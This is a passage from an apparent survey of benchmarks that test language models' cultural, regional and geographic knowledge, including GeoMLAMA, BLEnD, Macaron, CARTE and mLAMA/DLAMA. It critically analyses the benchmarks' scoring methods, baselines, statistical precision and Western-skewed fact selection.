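### How precise the scores are

Each GPT-3 score for one language and one country is based on 25 questions. Some of these have more than one gold answer, so one more correct answer raises the score by a little over 3 percentage points. A 6-point gap between two countries may therefore come from only two answers.

The standard error better shows how much luck affects a score. It is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For 25 independent questions and a true accuracy of 60%, it is about 10 points, so a GPT-3 score of 60% for one country is compatible with a true accuracy between about 40% and 80%. The average over five countries is more reliable, with a standard error of about 4 points if all 125 questions are independent.

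For the other models, each figure comes from 125 prompts, which are 25 questions in five wordings each. If a model always answered all five wordings of a question the same way, the extra wordings would add no information, and a score of 35% would have a standard error of about 10 points. If the wordings behaved like separate questions, it would be about 4 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. Most of the scores fall within a range of 10 points, so chance could often explain the differences behind a claim that one language is the best for a given country, or that a larger model is worse than a smaller one. Comparisons over the same questions are somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest, because a hard question is hard for both models. The general finding that native languages have no clear advantage is more reliable than any particular ranking, since it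 draws on many models and countries.

### Scores without the country's name

The appendix also contains tables for prompts that do not name a country, which show how many gold answers a model would get right by default. These scores are often higher than the scores for complete prompts, although one would expect them to be lower. For mT5-base in English, the average accuracy is about 26% with the country named and about 48% without it. The same pattern appears for many other combinations of model and language, but not all.

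The two mT5-base figures, 48% without the country in the prompt and 26% with it, seem to come from different scoring rules. When a prompt names no country, l and l′ are equal, so s is 0 for every candidate and calibration can't rank them. The 48% must therefore come from uncalibrated scores, while the 26% seems to come from calibrated ones. Both the prompt and the scoring rule changed between the tables, and either could have caused the drop, so the figures don't establish that mT5-base knows more about a country when the prompt doesn't name it.

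The comparison therefore does not show that naming the country confused the model. Testing this would require the uncalibrated accuracy for prompts that name the country. An accuracy of about 60%, for example, would mean that the name was helping and calibration was hiding the benefit, while 26% would mean that the name was hurting accuracy.

A model can get almost half of the gold answers right, about twice as many as by guessing, without using any information about the country. A score of 30% to 40% on GeoMLAMA is therefore not evidence that a model can tell countries apart, unless calibration has removed the default answers. If the 26% is a calibrated score, the country's name moved mT5-base towards the right answer no more often than chance would. The model could still have some knowledge of the countries, because calibration tends to reject right answers that are also defaults. For example,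 a model could do well on chopsticks and badly on white wedding dresses, and score close to chance overall.

Default answers do so well because the five countries have many answers in common. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, counted how often each country's gold answers match those for the United States. Out of 125 prompts, 25 match for China, 45 for India, and 65 each for Iran and Kenya. Iran and the United States have matching answers in all six examples in the table near the start of this section.

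These counts imply that a system that ignored the country and gave the American answer to every question would score 100% for the United States, 52% for Iran, 52% for Kenya, 36% for India and 20% for China. The average is 52%, close to the 48% that mT5-base gets without a country name. mT5-base may not have been giving American answers, since a system that gave the most common answer to each question would also do well. Either way, 25% is too low a baseline for uncalibrated scores on this benchmark.

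The same baseline helps test the claim that models have no bias towards the United States. Calibrated scores are poor evidence for this claim because calibration subtracts a model's defaults. If those defaults were American, calibration would lower the model's score for the United States and hide the bias. The prompts without a country are more relevant. On these, a model with strongly American defaults would score very high for the United States, very low for China, and in between for Iran and Kenya. Good scores for Iran and Kenya would not show that a model is balanced, because American answers are right for both countries about half the time.

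Readers can't run this check on the BERT-type models from the published paper. The appendix table that should give their scores without a country contains the same numbers as the table with the country named, probably because someone pasted the wrong table. Yin and colleagues may well be right about these models too, but the published evidence covers only the mT5 and XGLM families.

### GeoMLAMA with newer models

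Later researchers have adapted GeoMLAMA to test chatbots. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions that listed the candidates and asked the model to choose the best one to fill the blank. They read the answer from the text the model wrote and did not use calibration. The table shows their results for English prompts as percentages. The averages and the last row are calculated from the published figures, using the counts by Qi and colleagues for the last row.

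| Model | United States | China | India | Iran | Kenya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 45 | 48 | 59 | 31 | 39 | 44 |
| Falcon 40B | 62 | 63 | 62 | 42 | 42 | 54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 50 | 57 | 24 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60 | 70 | 68 | 49 | 54 | 60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 50 | 54 | 67 | 34 | 49 | 51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 74 | 68 | 76 | 53 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 51 | 57 | 69 |
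| GPT-4 | 81 | 85 | 81 | 44 | 53 | 69 |
| American answer to every question | 100 | 20 | 36 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

These scores are much higher than those of the original 11 models, but the two sets are not directly comparable because part of the difference comes from more generous marking. Shen and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains any one of the gold answers. A model that says only "rice" for Iran gets full marks, whereas the original metric would give it half. A model that repeated the whole list of options would also be marked correct every time. The result for mT0, a 13-billion-parameter model derived from mT5 and trained to follow instructions, allows a partial comparison between the older and newer figures. It averaged 43% in English under the same generous rule.

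Within each of the three open families, the larger model scored 10 to 16 points higher, which again contradicts the original finding about size. It is hard to say how much of the gain is cultural knowledge, because larger models are also better at following instructions and choosing from a list, both of which help with multiple-choice questions. Scores also changed when Shen and colleagues put two solved questions before each new one. GPT-3.5's score for Kenya rose from 57% to 66%, although the examples were chosen at random and most could not have contained the fact being tested. Its score for Iran rose by only 3 points, and its score for China fell by 3.

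The last row is a more useful baseline than chance. For China, GPT-4 scored 85%, while a system that gave American answers would score about 20%, so GPT-4 must have been using the country's name, and mostly correctly. The same is true of India. But for Iran, GPT-4 scored only 44%, below the 52% that American answers would earn, and for Kenya it scored 53%, almost the same as the baseline.

GPT-4 was right about the United States 81% of the time. If it had given the same answers for Iran, and its errors had been spread evenly, it would have scored roughly 42% from the questions on which the two countries agree (0.81 × 0.52), plus a few correct answers by chance on the others. Its actual score of 44% is no better than that, so it is not evidence that GPT-4 knew how Iran differs from the United States. The published figures do not show whether GPT-4 repeated its American answers or gave distinct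 answers that were often wrong. Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores for Iran and Kenya to a lack of text about these countries in the training data, which is plausible, though they did not measure it.

The GPT-4 version tested was from June 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what leading models know today. They are more useful for showing how to read the benchmark. The 69% average combines very good results for two countries with distinctive answers and results for two others that a system could match without knowing anything about either country, so it doesn't indicate moderately good knowledge of all four.

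Shen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, hiding the country in sentences about cultures and asking the model to name it. The sentences came from CANDLE, a collection that other researchers had extracted from the web. This test is close to what GeoMLAMA's calibration measures, since both depend on how strongly a fact points to a country. GPT-4 was right for 90% of the sentences about India but 70% of those about the United States. Two published examples suggest why. "Ayurveda" points directly to India, whereas the statement that people "spend a lot of money on clothes every year", for which the gold answer is "Americans", could be about dozens of countries. A model can know a great deal about American life and still do badly on this test, because naming the country depends on how distinctive the facts are.

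Unlike Yin and colleagues, they found evidence of an American default. In another test, they gave models statements that are true everywhere, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", and asked in which of the five countries each was most likely to be true. GPT-4 chose the United States 59% of the time and Iran 1%. Across all the models, the United States was chosen 2.7 times as often as the next country. The question is odd because it has no right answer but forces a choice, and some models often declined to choose. It also measures which country a model names when it has to pick one, not whose customs it describes when the prompt mentions no country.

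Qi and colleagues come closer to testing the second of these. In 2026 they ran GeoMLAMA on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters without naming any country, so the language of the prompt was the only clue to which country was meant. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, they report separate results for prompts whose answers differ between two countries. On the 100 prompts where the Chinese and American answers differ, the model gave the American answer 36% of the time in English and the Chinese answer 56% of the time in Chinese. On the 60 prompts where the Iranian and American answers differ, it gave the American answer 22% of the time in English and the Iranian answer 16% of the time in Persian.

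Qwen2.5 therefore often did not give American answers to questions in English, which fits the original conclusion. But the model comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and models from American companies may behave differently. The figures for Iran are also based on only 12 questions, each worded in five ways. The low score of 16% in Persian suggests that the language did little to steer the model toward Iranian answers, but the wrong answers were not necessarily American, and Qi and colleagues do not report what they were.

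## Template benchmarks written for current models

Recent cultural benchmarks seldom ask the model to fill in a blank, because chatbots answer questions. Many still use a template with a slot for the country or region, because it lets researchers compare places on the same question. In "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", for example, the name of a country or region replaces "your country". The model writes a short answer or picks one from a list, and the tester compares it with the gold answer.

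The alternative is for people in each country to write questions from scratch. More than 350 researchers did this for *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages. In one part, more than half the examples mention local foods, customs or other cultural features. However, a low score for one language may only mean that its contributors wrote harder questions. Global PIQA therefore has a second part with the same questions in 131 language varieties, but these are mostly free of local culture. Templates are a compromise between locally written questions and identical questions for every language.

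### BLEnD: putting the same questions to people in 16 places

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, collected questions like the one about snacks from people in 16 countries and regions. The questions cover food, sports, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. Removing duplicates and questions that made sense for only one country left 500 templates.

Five people from each place then answered each question in their own words, with up to three answers per person. Reviewers merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep" and counted the votes. GeoMLAMA's gold answers also came from people, but BLEnD's vote counts show how much its respondents agreed.

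In BLEnD's short-answer test, a model is right if its answer matches any answer from any of the five people, so a question can have up to 15 gold answers. In the multiple-choice test, the gold answer is the one with the most votes, and the three wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question.

The 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Both the country and the language differ, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge. The errors of GPT-4, the best of these models, are more informative. Reviewers judged 48% of its wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. It often answered questions about food in the Indonesian province of West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the occasion.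 This resembles the association between "Chinese" and "red" described earlier. Most of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea gave the South Korean point of view.

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues) built 313 templates from BLEnD's questions for models that process images. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 33 combinations of language and culture and ran it as a competition. The winning team averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, the same as GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with simple instructions. GPT-4.1 scored 85% for Singapore in English and 31% for Morocco in Arabic. These scores probably understate what the systems knew, because the organisers accepted only exact matches, apart from differences such as accents and word endings. They also warn that some models may have trained on the original BLEnD, public since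 2024, so their main results cover only the new data.

### Macaron: wrong options from the same culture

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) has 100 templates, many with several slots. Each slot has a type, such as [COUNTRY], [PERSON] or [FOOD1], that limits what can go in it. One template is "In [CULTURE/REGION], how many days after death is [RITUAL/EVENT] traditionally performed?"

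Every template has two sets of tags. One set gives the type of reasoning the template requires: mathematical, commonsense, causal, temporal, logical, spatial or multi-hop (combining two or more steps). The other gives its subject, from a list of 22 cultural aspects that includes food, funerals, naming and transport. The tags help a tester find out whether a model did badly because the question was about funerals or because it involved counting.

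For each of 20 countries, Elsetohy and colleagues hired two native speakers of one local language through Upwork, a website for freelance work. These annotators filled the slots in English, wrote one right answer and three wrong ones, and translated the result into their own language. They had instructions to prefer everyday knowledge to tourist clichés and obscure trivia, and to skip templates that did not suit their culture. This produced 1,977 questions, or about 99 per country, each in two languages. Every question also has a true statement and a false one in both languages, so the total number of test items is:

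1,977 × (2 multiple-choice versions + 4 statements) = 11,862

The annotators also had to take the wrong options from the same culture as the right one. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark contains the question "What soup do people in South Korea traditionally eat on their birthday?" The answer is seaweed soup. If the other options are borscht, miso soup and gazpacho, a model can succeed by choosing the one that sounds most Korean. If they are rice-cake soup (associated with New Year), red-bean porridge (the winter solstice) and ginseng chicken soup (the hottest days of summer), it needs to have learned which dish Koreans eat on birthdays. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are closer to the first version and Macaron's to the second.

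The same-culture rule makes it harder for a model to answer correctly through a loose association with a country. It also means that the options, unlike BLEnD's, don't test whether a model confuses one country with another. Annotators chose what to put in the slots, so the same template can produce harder questions for one country than for another. For example, one template involves counting the provinces smaller than a given province, which is harder in a country with many provinces of similar size. Macaron is therefore better for comparing languages than for ranking countries by how well a model knows them, since the English and local versions contain the same facts.

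### What the models got right and wrong

Macaron's published results have 21 entries for 18 models, because three models appear both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows some of these scores as percentages. Guessing would score 25% on multiple-choice questions and 50% on true-or-false questions.

| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, local | True/false, English | True/false, local | Overall |
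|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 89.5 | 89.1 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.8 | 87.0 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 79.0 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.2 | 80.2 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (thinking) | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 70.1 | 65.9 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 71.2 |
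| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 43.8 | 39.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
| Average of all 21 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Elsetohy and colleagues report that closed thinking models scored 80.8% on average, compared with 74.8% for other closed models and 58.0% for open-weight ones. But all three closed thinking models are versions of Gemini, and seven of the 12 open-weight entries are small models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Thinking had mixed effects when the same model was tested with and without it, raising the overall score of DeepSeek V3.1 by 6.5 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 2.6, but lowering that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.5.

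On multiple-choice questions, the open-weight models scored 6.8 points lower in the local language than in English, while the gap was 2.3 points for the standard closed models and 1.3 for the thinking ones. Both versions of a question concern the same fact, so the gap can't come from harder facts. Gemini 3 Flash did equally well in both versions, so bad translations are also unlikely to be the main reason. Some models apparently can use a fact in English but not in, say, Yoruba. The gap was largest for Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. China was almost the only exception to the lower local-language scores, perhaps because several of the models were Chinese.

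Differences between countries were much larger. GPT-5 Chat got 89.5% of the multiple-choice questions about India right and 50% of those about Ethiopia. (The paper labels these as local-language scores, but they fit its overall results only if they are averages of the English and local versions.)

In the easiest template, at 92.5%, the model names the country where a person with a given surname was probably born. Inferring a birthplace from a name is a shortcut in LAMA, but it is the right way to answer here. The options also must be countries, so the rule about same-culture options can't apply. Other easy templates involve matching authors with a literary tradition or choosing clothes for a place and month.

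The five hardest templates all begin or end with a count, such as how many of four gifts are suitable for a wedding (37.5%) or how many provinces are smaller than a given one (35.8%). Mathematical questions were the hardest type for 20 of the 21 entries. Elsetohy and colleagues point out that such questions require both the facts and an exact calculation. The need for an exact count can by itself explain much of the difficulty. If two of the four gifts are suitable and a model judges each gift correctly 80% of the time, it will get the count right only about 51% of the time, even including cases where mistakes cancel out, so a low score on counting doesn't mean that a model knows little about wedding gifts.

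Small models' scores also depend on how the tester reads their answers. Elsetohy and colleagues scored open-weight models by comparing the probabilities of the options, but had closed models write their answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to write its answers too, its English multiple-choice score fell from 54% to 39%. They attribute the drop to badly formatted output, but they counted such failures in less than 2% of this model's answers, so most of the drop remains unexplained. The other small models' scores changed much less.

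All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) gives Macaron scores for some newer small models. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 63% for China and 4% for Ethiopia. Random guessing would score 25%, so ignorance of Ethiopia alone can't explain the 4%. The model probably failed to produce a usable answer to most of the questions in Amharic, which makes scores like this a poor measure of what a model knows.

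### True and false statements in pairs

A model can get half of the true/false statements right by always replying "true". To detect this, Elsetohy and colleagues also score the statements in pairs. Each pair comes from one question, with the right answer in one statement and a wrong answer in the other. The model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so a model that always replies "true" scores zero on the pairs.

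On average, the models got 65.8% of single statements right but only 36.6% of pairs. These two figures also reveal how often the models gave the same reply to both statements. Let a be the accuracy on single statements, p the share of pairs with both replies right, and m the share with exactly one right. A pair with one right reply counts half towards a, so:

a = p + m ÷ 2, and therefore m = 2 × (a − p)

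Since one statement is true and the other false, getting exactly one right means giving the same reply to both. The last two columns of the table use this formula. The averages for this test count DeepSeek V3.1 among the closed models, although the paper's main results list it as open-weight.

| | Single statements right | Pairs right | Same reply to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (thinking) | 78.4% | 62.1% | 33% | 5% |
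| Closed models (standard) | 71.7% | 48.4% | 47% | 5% |
| Open-weight models | 56.6% | 18.2% | 77% | 5% |
| All entries | 65.8% | 36.6% | 58% | 5% |
| Always "true" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The open-weight models got fewer pairs right than random guessing would. Elsetohy and colleagues conclude that shallow response patterns inflate the scores on single statements. The third column supports this conclusion, showing that these models gave the same reply to both statements in about three-quarters of pairs.

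But the paired score can also understate a model's knowledge. When the open-weight models gave different replies to the two statements in a pair, the replies were the right way round 78% of the time (18.2 out of every 23.2 cases), compared with 50% by chance. These models could often identify the more plausible of two statements, but they were poor at deciding whether a single statement was plausible enough to be called true. Comparing the probabilities of the two statements, as BEAR does with its candidates, would remove that difficulty.

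### What agreement between annotators establishes

Three more native speakers in each country checked Macaron by answering every multiple-choice question in the local language, without seeing the original answers. All three chose the same option for 90.9% of questions on average, ranging from 87.0% in South Africa to 94.8% in China. Three people guessing at random would all agree about 6% of the time. If the speakers answered independently, each would have to choose the usual answer about 97% of the time to reach 90.9%.

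This is good evidence that the questions are clear and that people from the country can recognise the intended answer. It does not directly measure how many gold answers are right, because three people can agree on an answer that the annotator marked as wrong. Elsetohy and colleagues reviewed such cases and changed the gold answer where the verifiers were right.

BLEnD's figure is much lower. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five, or 63%, and even complete disagreement would give 20%, because the top answer always has at least one vote. Much of the difference between 91% and 63% probably comes from the format, since people can agree on the best option in a list even if most of them don't do the same thing. For BLEnD's question about when people typically have dinner, three Spaniards might say 20:30, 21:00 and 22:00 if they answer freely, but all choose 21:00 from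 a list in which the other options are 17:00, 18:00 and 19:00.

The rules for writing questions also filter out disagreement. Macaron's questions must have exactly one right option, and Myung and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions on which no two annotators gave the same answer. These rules make the scores easier to interpret, but they also make the tests less likely to include customs that vary from one family to the next. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows which customs vary.

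Using the majority's answer also affects what a score means. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies cultural consensus theory, a method that infers a group's shared answers from its members' replies and then measures how close each person or model comes to them. This closeness is called "competence", but the paper warns against reading a higher value as better cultural knowledge. Someone who follows a minority's customs and knows them well would score lower than someone who knows only the majority's.

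The choice of annotators matters too, because benchmarks can use different groups of people to represent the same country. Macaron's questions about Nigeria are in Yoruba, while BLEnD covers only the north of the country, in Hausa. For India, Macaron uses Hindi speakers and BLEnD uses people from Assam. Macaron's annotators are also unusually well educated. Both annotators for Indonesia, for example, are men with doctorates. BLEnD acknowledges that its five annotators per place sometimes came from a single locality.

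People may want more from a model than correct, widely shared facts. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), three annotators rated models' replies to 1,623 Arabic prompts for cultural appropriateness. Gemini and GPT-5 seldom lost points for factual inaccuracy (6%) but lost them more often for a secular or Western framing (28%). A multiple-choice test of facts would miss the framing problem.

### Regions within a country

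*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026) addresses variation within one country by testing knowledge of the 13 regions of metropolitan France. Gemini 3 Flash generated its 4,354 multiple-choice questions from French documents rather than from templates with slots. The questions cover subjects such as traditions, language, industry and transport. Each has one right answer, three wrong ones (often from other regions) and "I don't know", which counts as wrong.

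Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions and judged 89% of them correct, 7% incorrect and 4% uncertain. Another model, Claude Opus 5, screened the rest, using these verdicts as examples. It also rated how specific each question was to its region. A question could not get the top rating if swapping in another region's name would not change its answer. This check is useful for any template that includes a place name.

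Almeida Carneiro and colleagues then tested 32 open-weight models and returned to the volunteers the 190 questions that fewer than 10% of the models answered correctly. The volunteers rejected 41 of these, leaving 3,132 questions in the benchmark. This second check probably raises scores slightly, because it could remove faulty questions that models were marked wrong on, but not those where they happened to choose the incorrect gold answer.

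CARTE tested much newer models than Macaron did. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.2% and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 85.4%. The best of the 32 open-weight models, the French-built Luciole with 23 billion parameters, scored 75.6%. On the hardest questions, Gemini scored about 89% and none of the 32 exceeded 41%. These questions are defined as the ones the 32 models mostly failed, so the gap on them exaggerates Gemini's overall lead.

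Gemini may also have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini wrote the questions. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that the phrasing may be familiar to it. It could also benefit if both versions make the same mistake about a region. But GLM-5.3 had neither advantage and still did well, so leading models do know a good deal about French regions. France is one of the best-documented countries, however, so these scores don't show how well the same models know the regions of Ethiopia.

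Models do worse on smaller places. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested knowledge of individual counties. The best models reached 56.8% accuracy on narrative questions and stayed below 15.5% on numerical ones. Web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points but lowered the GPT models' accuracy by 11.4 points.

### Questions about direction and distance

*GeoBenchmark* returns to building questions from triples, and it tests spatial knowledge that a question about neighbouring countries can miss. Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues (2026) took the shapes and positions of places from YAGO2geo, a knowledge base with geographical data, and from maps of British electoral wards. They used these to derive triples for direction, distance and topology (relations such as sharing a border or lying inside another area). A triple such as (Ward A, north of, Ward B) becomes "Is Ward A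 north of Ward B?" The benchmark has about 26,000 yes/no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and 13,000 multiple-choice questions.

A model's training data is unlikely to include a sentence about the relative position of two obscure wards, so word association is less useful for such questions. To do well, a model would have to infer the answer from other facts about where the places are. *GPSBench* (2026) tests a related ability with coordinates, such as by asking which city lies at 48.86°N and 2.35°E (Paris).

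Abayomi and colleagues tested two small models, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B. The models scored 52–63% on questions with one spatial relation and below 35% on questions that combine three. If the first range comes from yes/no questions, it is little better than guessing. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models are poor at combining relations, but a model that judged each relation correctly 60% of the time would judge all three correctly only 22% of the time (0.6³), even if it had no trouble combining them. The researchers also found a strong bias towards particular options, as in Macaron's true/false test. Both models are far behind current ones, so these figures are a baseline rather than an estimate of what leading models can do.

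### Quiz questions and human players

Templates and documents both limit the subjects a test can cover. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, instead used questions that people had written for quiz nights and published on OpenQuizzDB, a French website. Their benchmark, TriviaRoomQA, has 8,640 questions in French, with 30 on each of 288 topics at three levels of difficulty. Of these, 3,300 also exist in five other European languages. Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

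The models did best on history and geography and worst on subjects such as music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. Larger models did better overall but had the same weak subjects. On average, the models answered 52% of the questions in the six-language set correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others.

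These results support the earlier distinction between encyclopedic and everyday knowledge, although much of the everyday knowledge here concerns popular culture rather than customs. They also show that the choice of topics can distort a comparison of places. Models scored higher on questions about Africa than about Europe, partly because, according to Mosolova and Seddah, the African questions include famous subjects such as Ancient Egypt, while the European ones include French cheeses and Belgian beers.

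Five French speakers answered the questions on the six easiest and six hardest topics for the models. The models outscored them on the easy topics, which included Alan Turing and cities of the world, but not on the hard ones, where the people did better and which included French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. On the hard topics, the people's scores fell gradually from the beginner to the expert questions, while the models' scores stayed near the 25% chance level. Mosolova and Seddah conclude that difficulty is different for models, which may do badly on even the easy questions about an unfamiliar topic.

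Mosolova and Seddah describe this as a small pilot, and its design favours the human participants on the hard topics. They chose those topics because the models did worst on them, so the participants were likely to do better. The participants were colleagues, four French and one Belgian, and several of the topics were French. The participants could also compare the four options before choosing, whereas the models received only the question and were scored on the probability of each option as a reply.

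That scoring method may affect the models' results more generally. Qwen3.5-9B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaRoomQA (47% against 51%) but better on CARTE (73% against 68%), where the prompt includes the list and models answer with a letter. The questions also differ, so the format may not be the reason.

All 30 models failed the same 362 questions, or 4.2% of the total. If the models had guessed independently, there would be only one or two such questions. So either the models tend to choose the same wrong options, or some of the gold answers are wrong. Mosolova and Seddah relied on the website's review and did not check every answer.

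## Audits of the facts and countries covered

If most of a benchmark's facts concern a few countries, a model can score well by knowing about those countries, and its score is a poor guide to what it knows about the rest of the world. This became a practical problem when researchers translated LAMA, because the translations kept the English version's facts.

### LAMA in 53 languages

Kassner and colleagues built mLAMA, a multilingual version of LAMA, to test mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They translated LAMA's templates with Google Translate, which covered 77 of those languages, and corrected any translations that had lost a slot. They looked up the names of people, places and things in Wikidata and Google's knowledge base.

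Many names were missing, which limited how many of LAMA's triples could be used in each language. English had 37,498 usable triples out of 39,567, but the average across languages was 34%. Keeping only the languages with more than 20% left 53, with an average of 43%.

Each language therefore has its own set of questions, some probably harder than others, which is why Kassner and colleagues report scores relative to English:

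relative score = P@1 in the language ÷ P@1 in English on the same triples

Suppose mBERT scores 20% in one language and 15% in another, but its English scores on the two sets are 40% and 20%. The two languages' scores are then 50% and 75% of the English ones, so the language with the lower raw score comes closer to mBERT's English performance.

The relative scores ranged from about 20% to almost 100% and were below 60% for 32 of the 53 languages. Kassner and colleagues concluded that mBERT does not store facts independently of language.

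The language of the prompt also affected which wrong answers mBERT gave most often. For the same triples, its most common answer to "[X] was created in [MASK]" was Germany in German (217 times), Italy in Italian (167) and the Netherlands in Dutch (172). In English it was Japan (170), so the most common answer was not always a country where people speak the prompt's language.

When Kassner and colleagues took the answer that most languages agreed on, P@1 rose from 35.0% to 41.1%, above the 38.5% of the English-only BERT. They think this is partly because prompts in different languages favour different countries, so the biases cancel out. Only Italian prompts, for example, favour Italy. The gain was just as large (25.7% to 32.1%) on a version of LAMA without facts that are easy to guess from names, so better guessing from names is unlikely to explain it.

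Comparing languages by relative score is still fair only if a fact is as easy to learn in one language as in another. Training data probably contains more about small French towns in English than in Korean, so a benchmark with many French towns puts Korean at a disadvantage even when the questions are the same in both languages.

### Where LAMA's facts come from

In *DLAMA*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) examined 26 relations that involve people or places. They counted a triple as Western if its subject or object belonged to one of 21 countries (the paper names only 20) in western and southern Europe, North America and Oceania. By this count, 63.6% of the triples in LAMA were Western, compared with 62.7% in X-FACTR (a similar benchmark in 23 languages) and 57.1% in T-REx (the larger collection from which both take their facts). About a tenth of the world's people live in these countries. The list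 leaves out Scandinavia and Poland, so a broader definition of the West would give a higher share.

The share varies widely by relation:

| Relation | Western share in T-REx | Western share in LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| Native language | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Place of birth | 68.2% | 77.4% |
| Capital | 44.8% | 62.0% |
| Shares border with | 76.6% | 57.4% |
| Country of citizenship | 63.8% | 41.9% |
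| Religion | 45.5% | 14.8% |
| All 26 relations | 57.1% | 63.6% |

LAMA has 436 Western facts about capitals, far more than there are Western countries, because Wikidata also lists the capitals of provinces and counties. For example, one mLAMA sentence gives Nice as the capital of Alpes-Maritimes, a French department. Scores on capitals therefore partly measure knowledge of Western local government.

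LAMA is more Western than T-REx, apparently because it takes at most 1,000 facts from each relation, while T-REx has hundreds of thousands for some relations and a few thousand for others. Keleg and Magdy suggest that the cause is LAMA's rule that every answer must be a single token. But by the figures in their table, if LAMA had drawn the same number of facts from each relation at random, about 63.3% would have been Western, almost the same as the actual 63.6%. The single-token rule may have changed the Western share within individual relations a good deal, but these changes nearly cancel out.

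The skew in T-REx itself is more important. T-REx includes a fact only if its creators could match it to the introduction of an English Wikipedia article, and those articles cover some countries much better than others. Keleg and Magdy later retrieved facts about several regions directly from Wikidata and checked how many were also in T-REx. T-REx contained 40% of the Western facts but 18% of the Arab ones. In a second comparison, it contained 44% of the Western facts and 23% of the East and Southeast Asian ones. This is good evidence that matching to English Wikipedia favours Western facts, although Wikidata may also be skewed.

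### When most answers are "Islam"

Most of LAMA's relations lean towards the West, but the religion relation leans away from it. In mLAMA, "Islam" is the gold answer to 53.7% of the English questions about the religion of a person or organisation, so a model could reach that score by always giving this answer.

With Russian prompts, mBERT scored 54.6%, nearly the same as the score from always giving this habitual answer. The Russian set has slightly different questions, so this comparison is approximate. mBERT scored 35.1% in Georgian, 30.1% in Korean, 23.1% in Arabic and only 1.5% in English, normally its best language.

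The English template, "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", caused much of that failure because it suits "Christian" better than "Christianity" and "Muslim" better than "Islam". Typed querying should have ruled out the adjectives, but seven triples mistakenly had them as gold answers, which put them on the candidate list. mBERT often chose them, and these answers counted as wrong.

Keleg and Magdy therefore merged the different forms and re-examined the predictions. The most frequent answer was Christianity in Armenian, Buddhism in Thai and Korean, and Hinduism in Tamil. In each case mBERT favoured a religion that people associate with the language, and it was usually wrong. mBERT now did well on both Arabic and Russian prompts, but Keleg and Magdy point out that this could reflect either knowledge of the subjects or a habit of favouring an answer that happens to be right. The results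 for Indonesian and Malay are better evidence of knowledge, because mBERT did about as well in those languages while giving more varied answers.

The same problem affects relations skewed towards the West. "French" is the gold answer to 60% of mLAMA's questions about native language, so a model that favours French appears to know the native languages of hundreds of people.

### How DLAMA selects its facts

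Keleg and Magdy built a new benchmark, DLAMA, by taking facts straight from Wikidata. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a relation and a group of countries, and retrieve all the matching triples. The query selects people by citizenship and places by location.
2. Rank the triples by the length of the Wikipedia article about the subject, using the longest version among the languages chosen for that country. Keleg and Magdy assume that editors take more care over facts in articles on which they have spent time. They preferred length to page views so that subjects from less-represented groups could still rank highly.
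3. Retrieve every correct object for each subject. Egypt is in both Africa and Asia, so either answer counts.
4. Retrieve the names in every language to be tested, and discard any triple that lacks one. All the languages then have the same questions, which mLAMA could not ensure.
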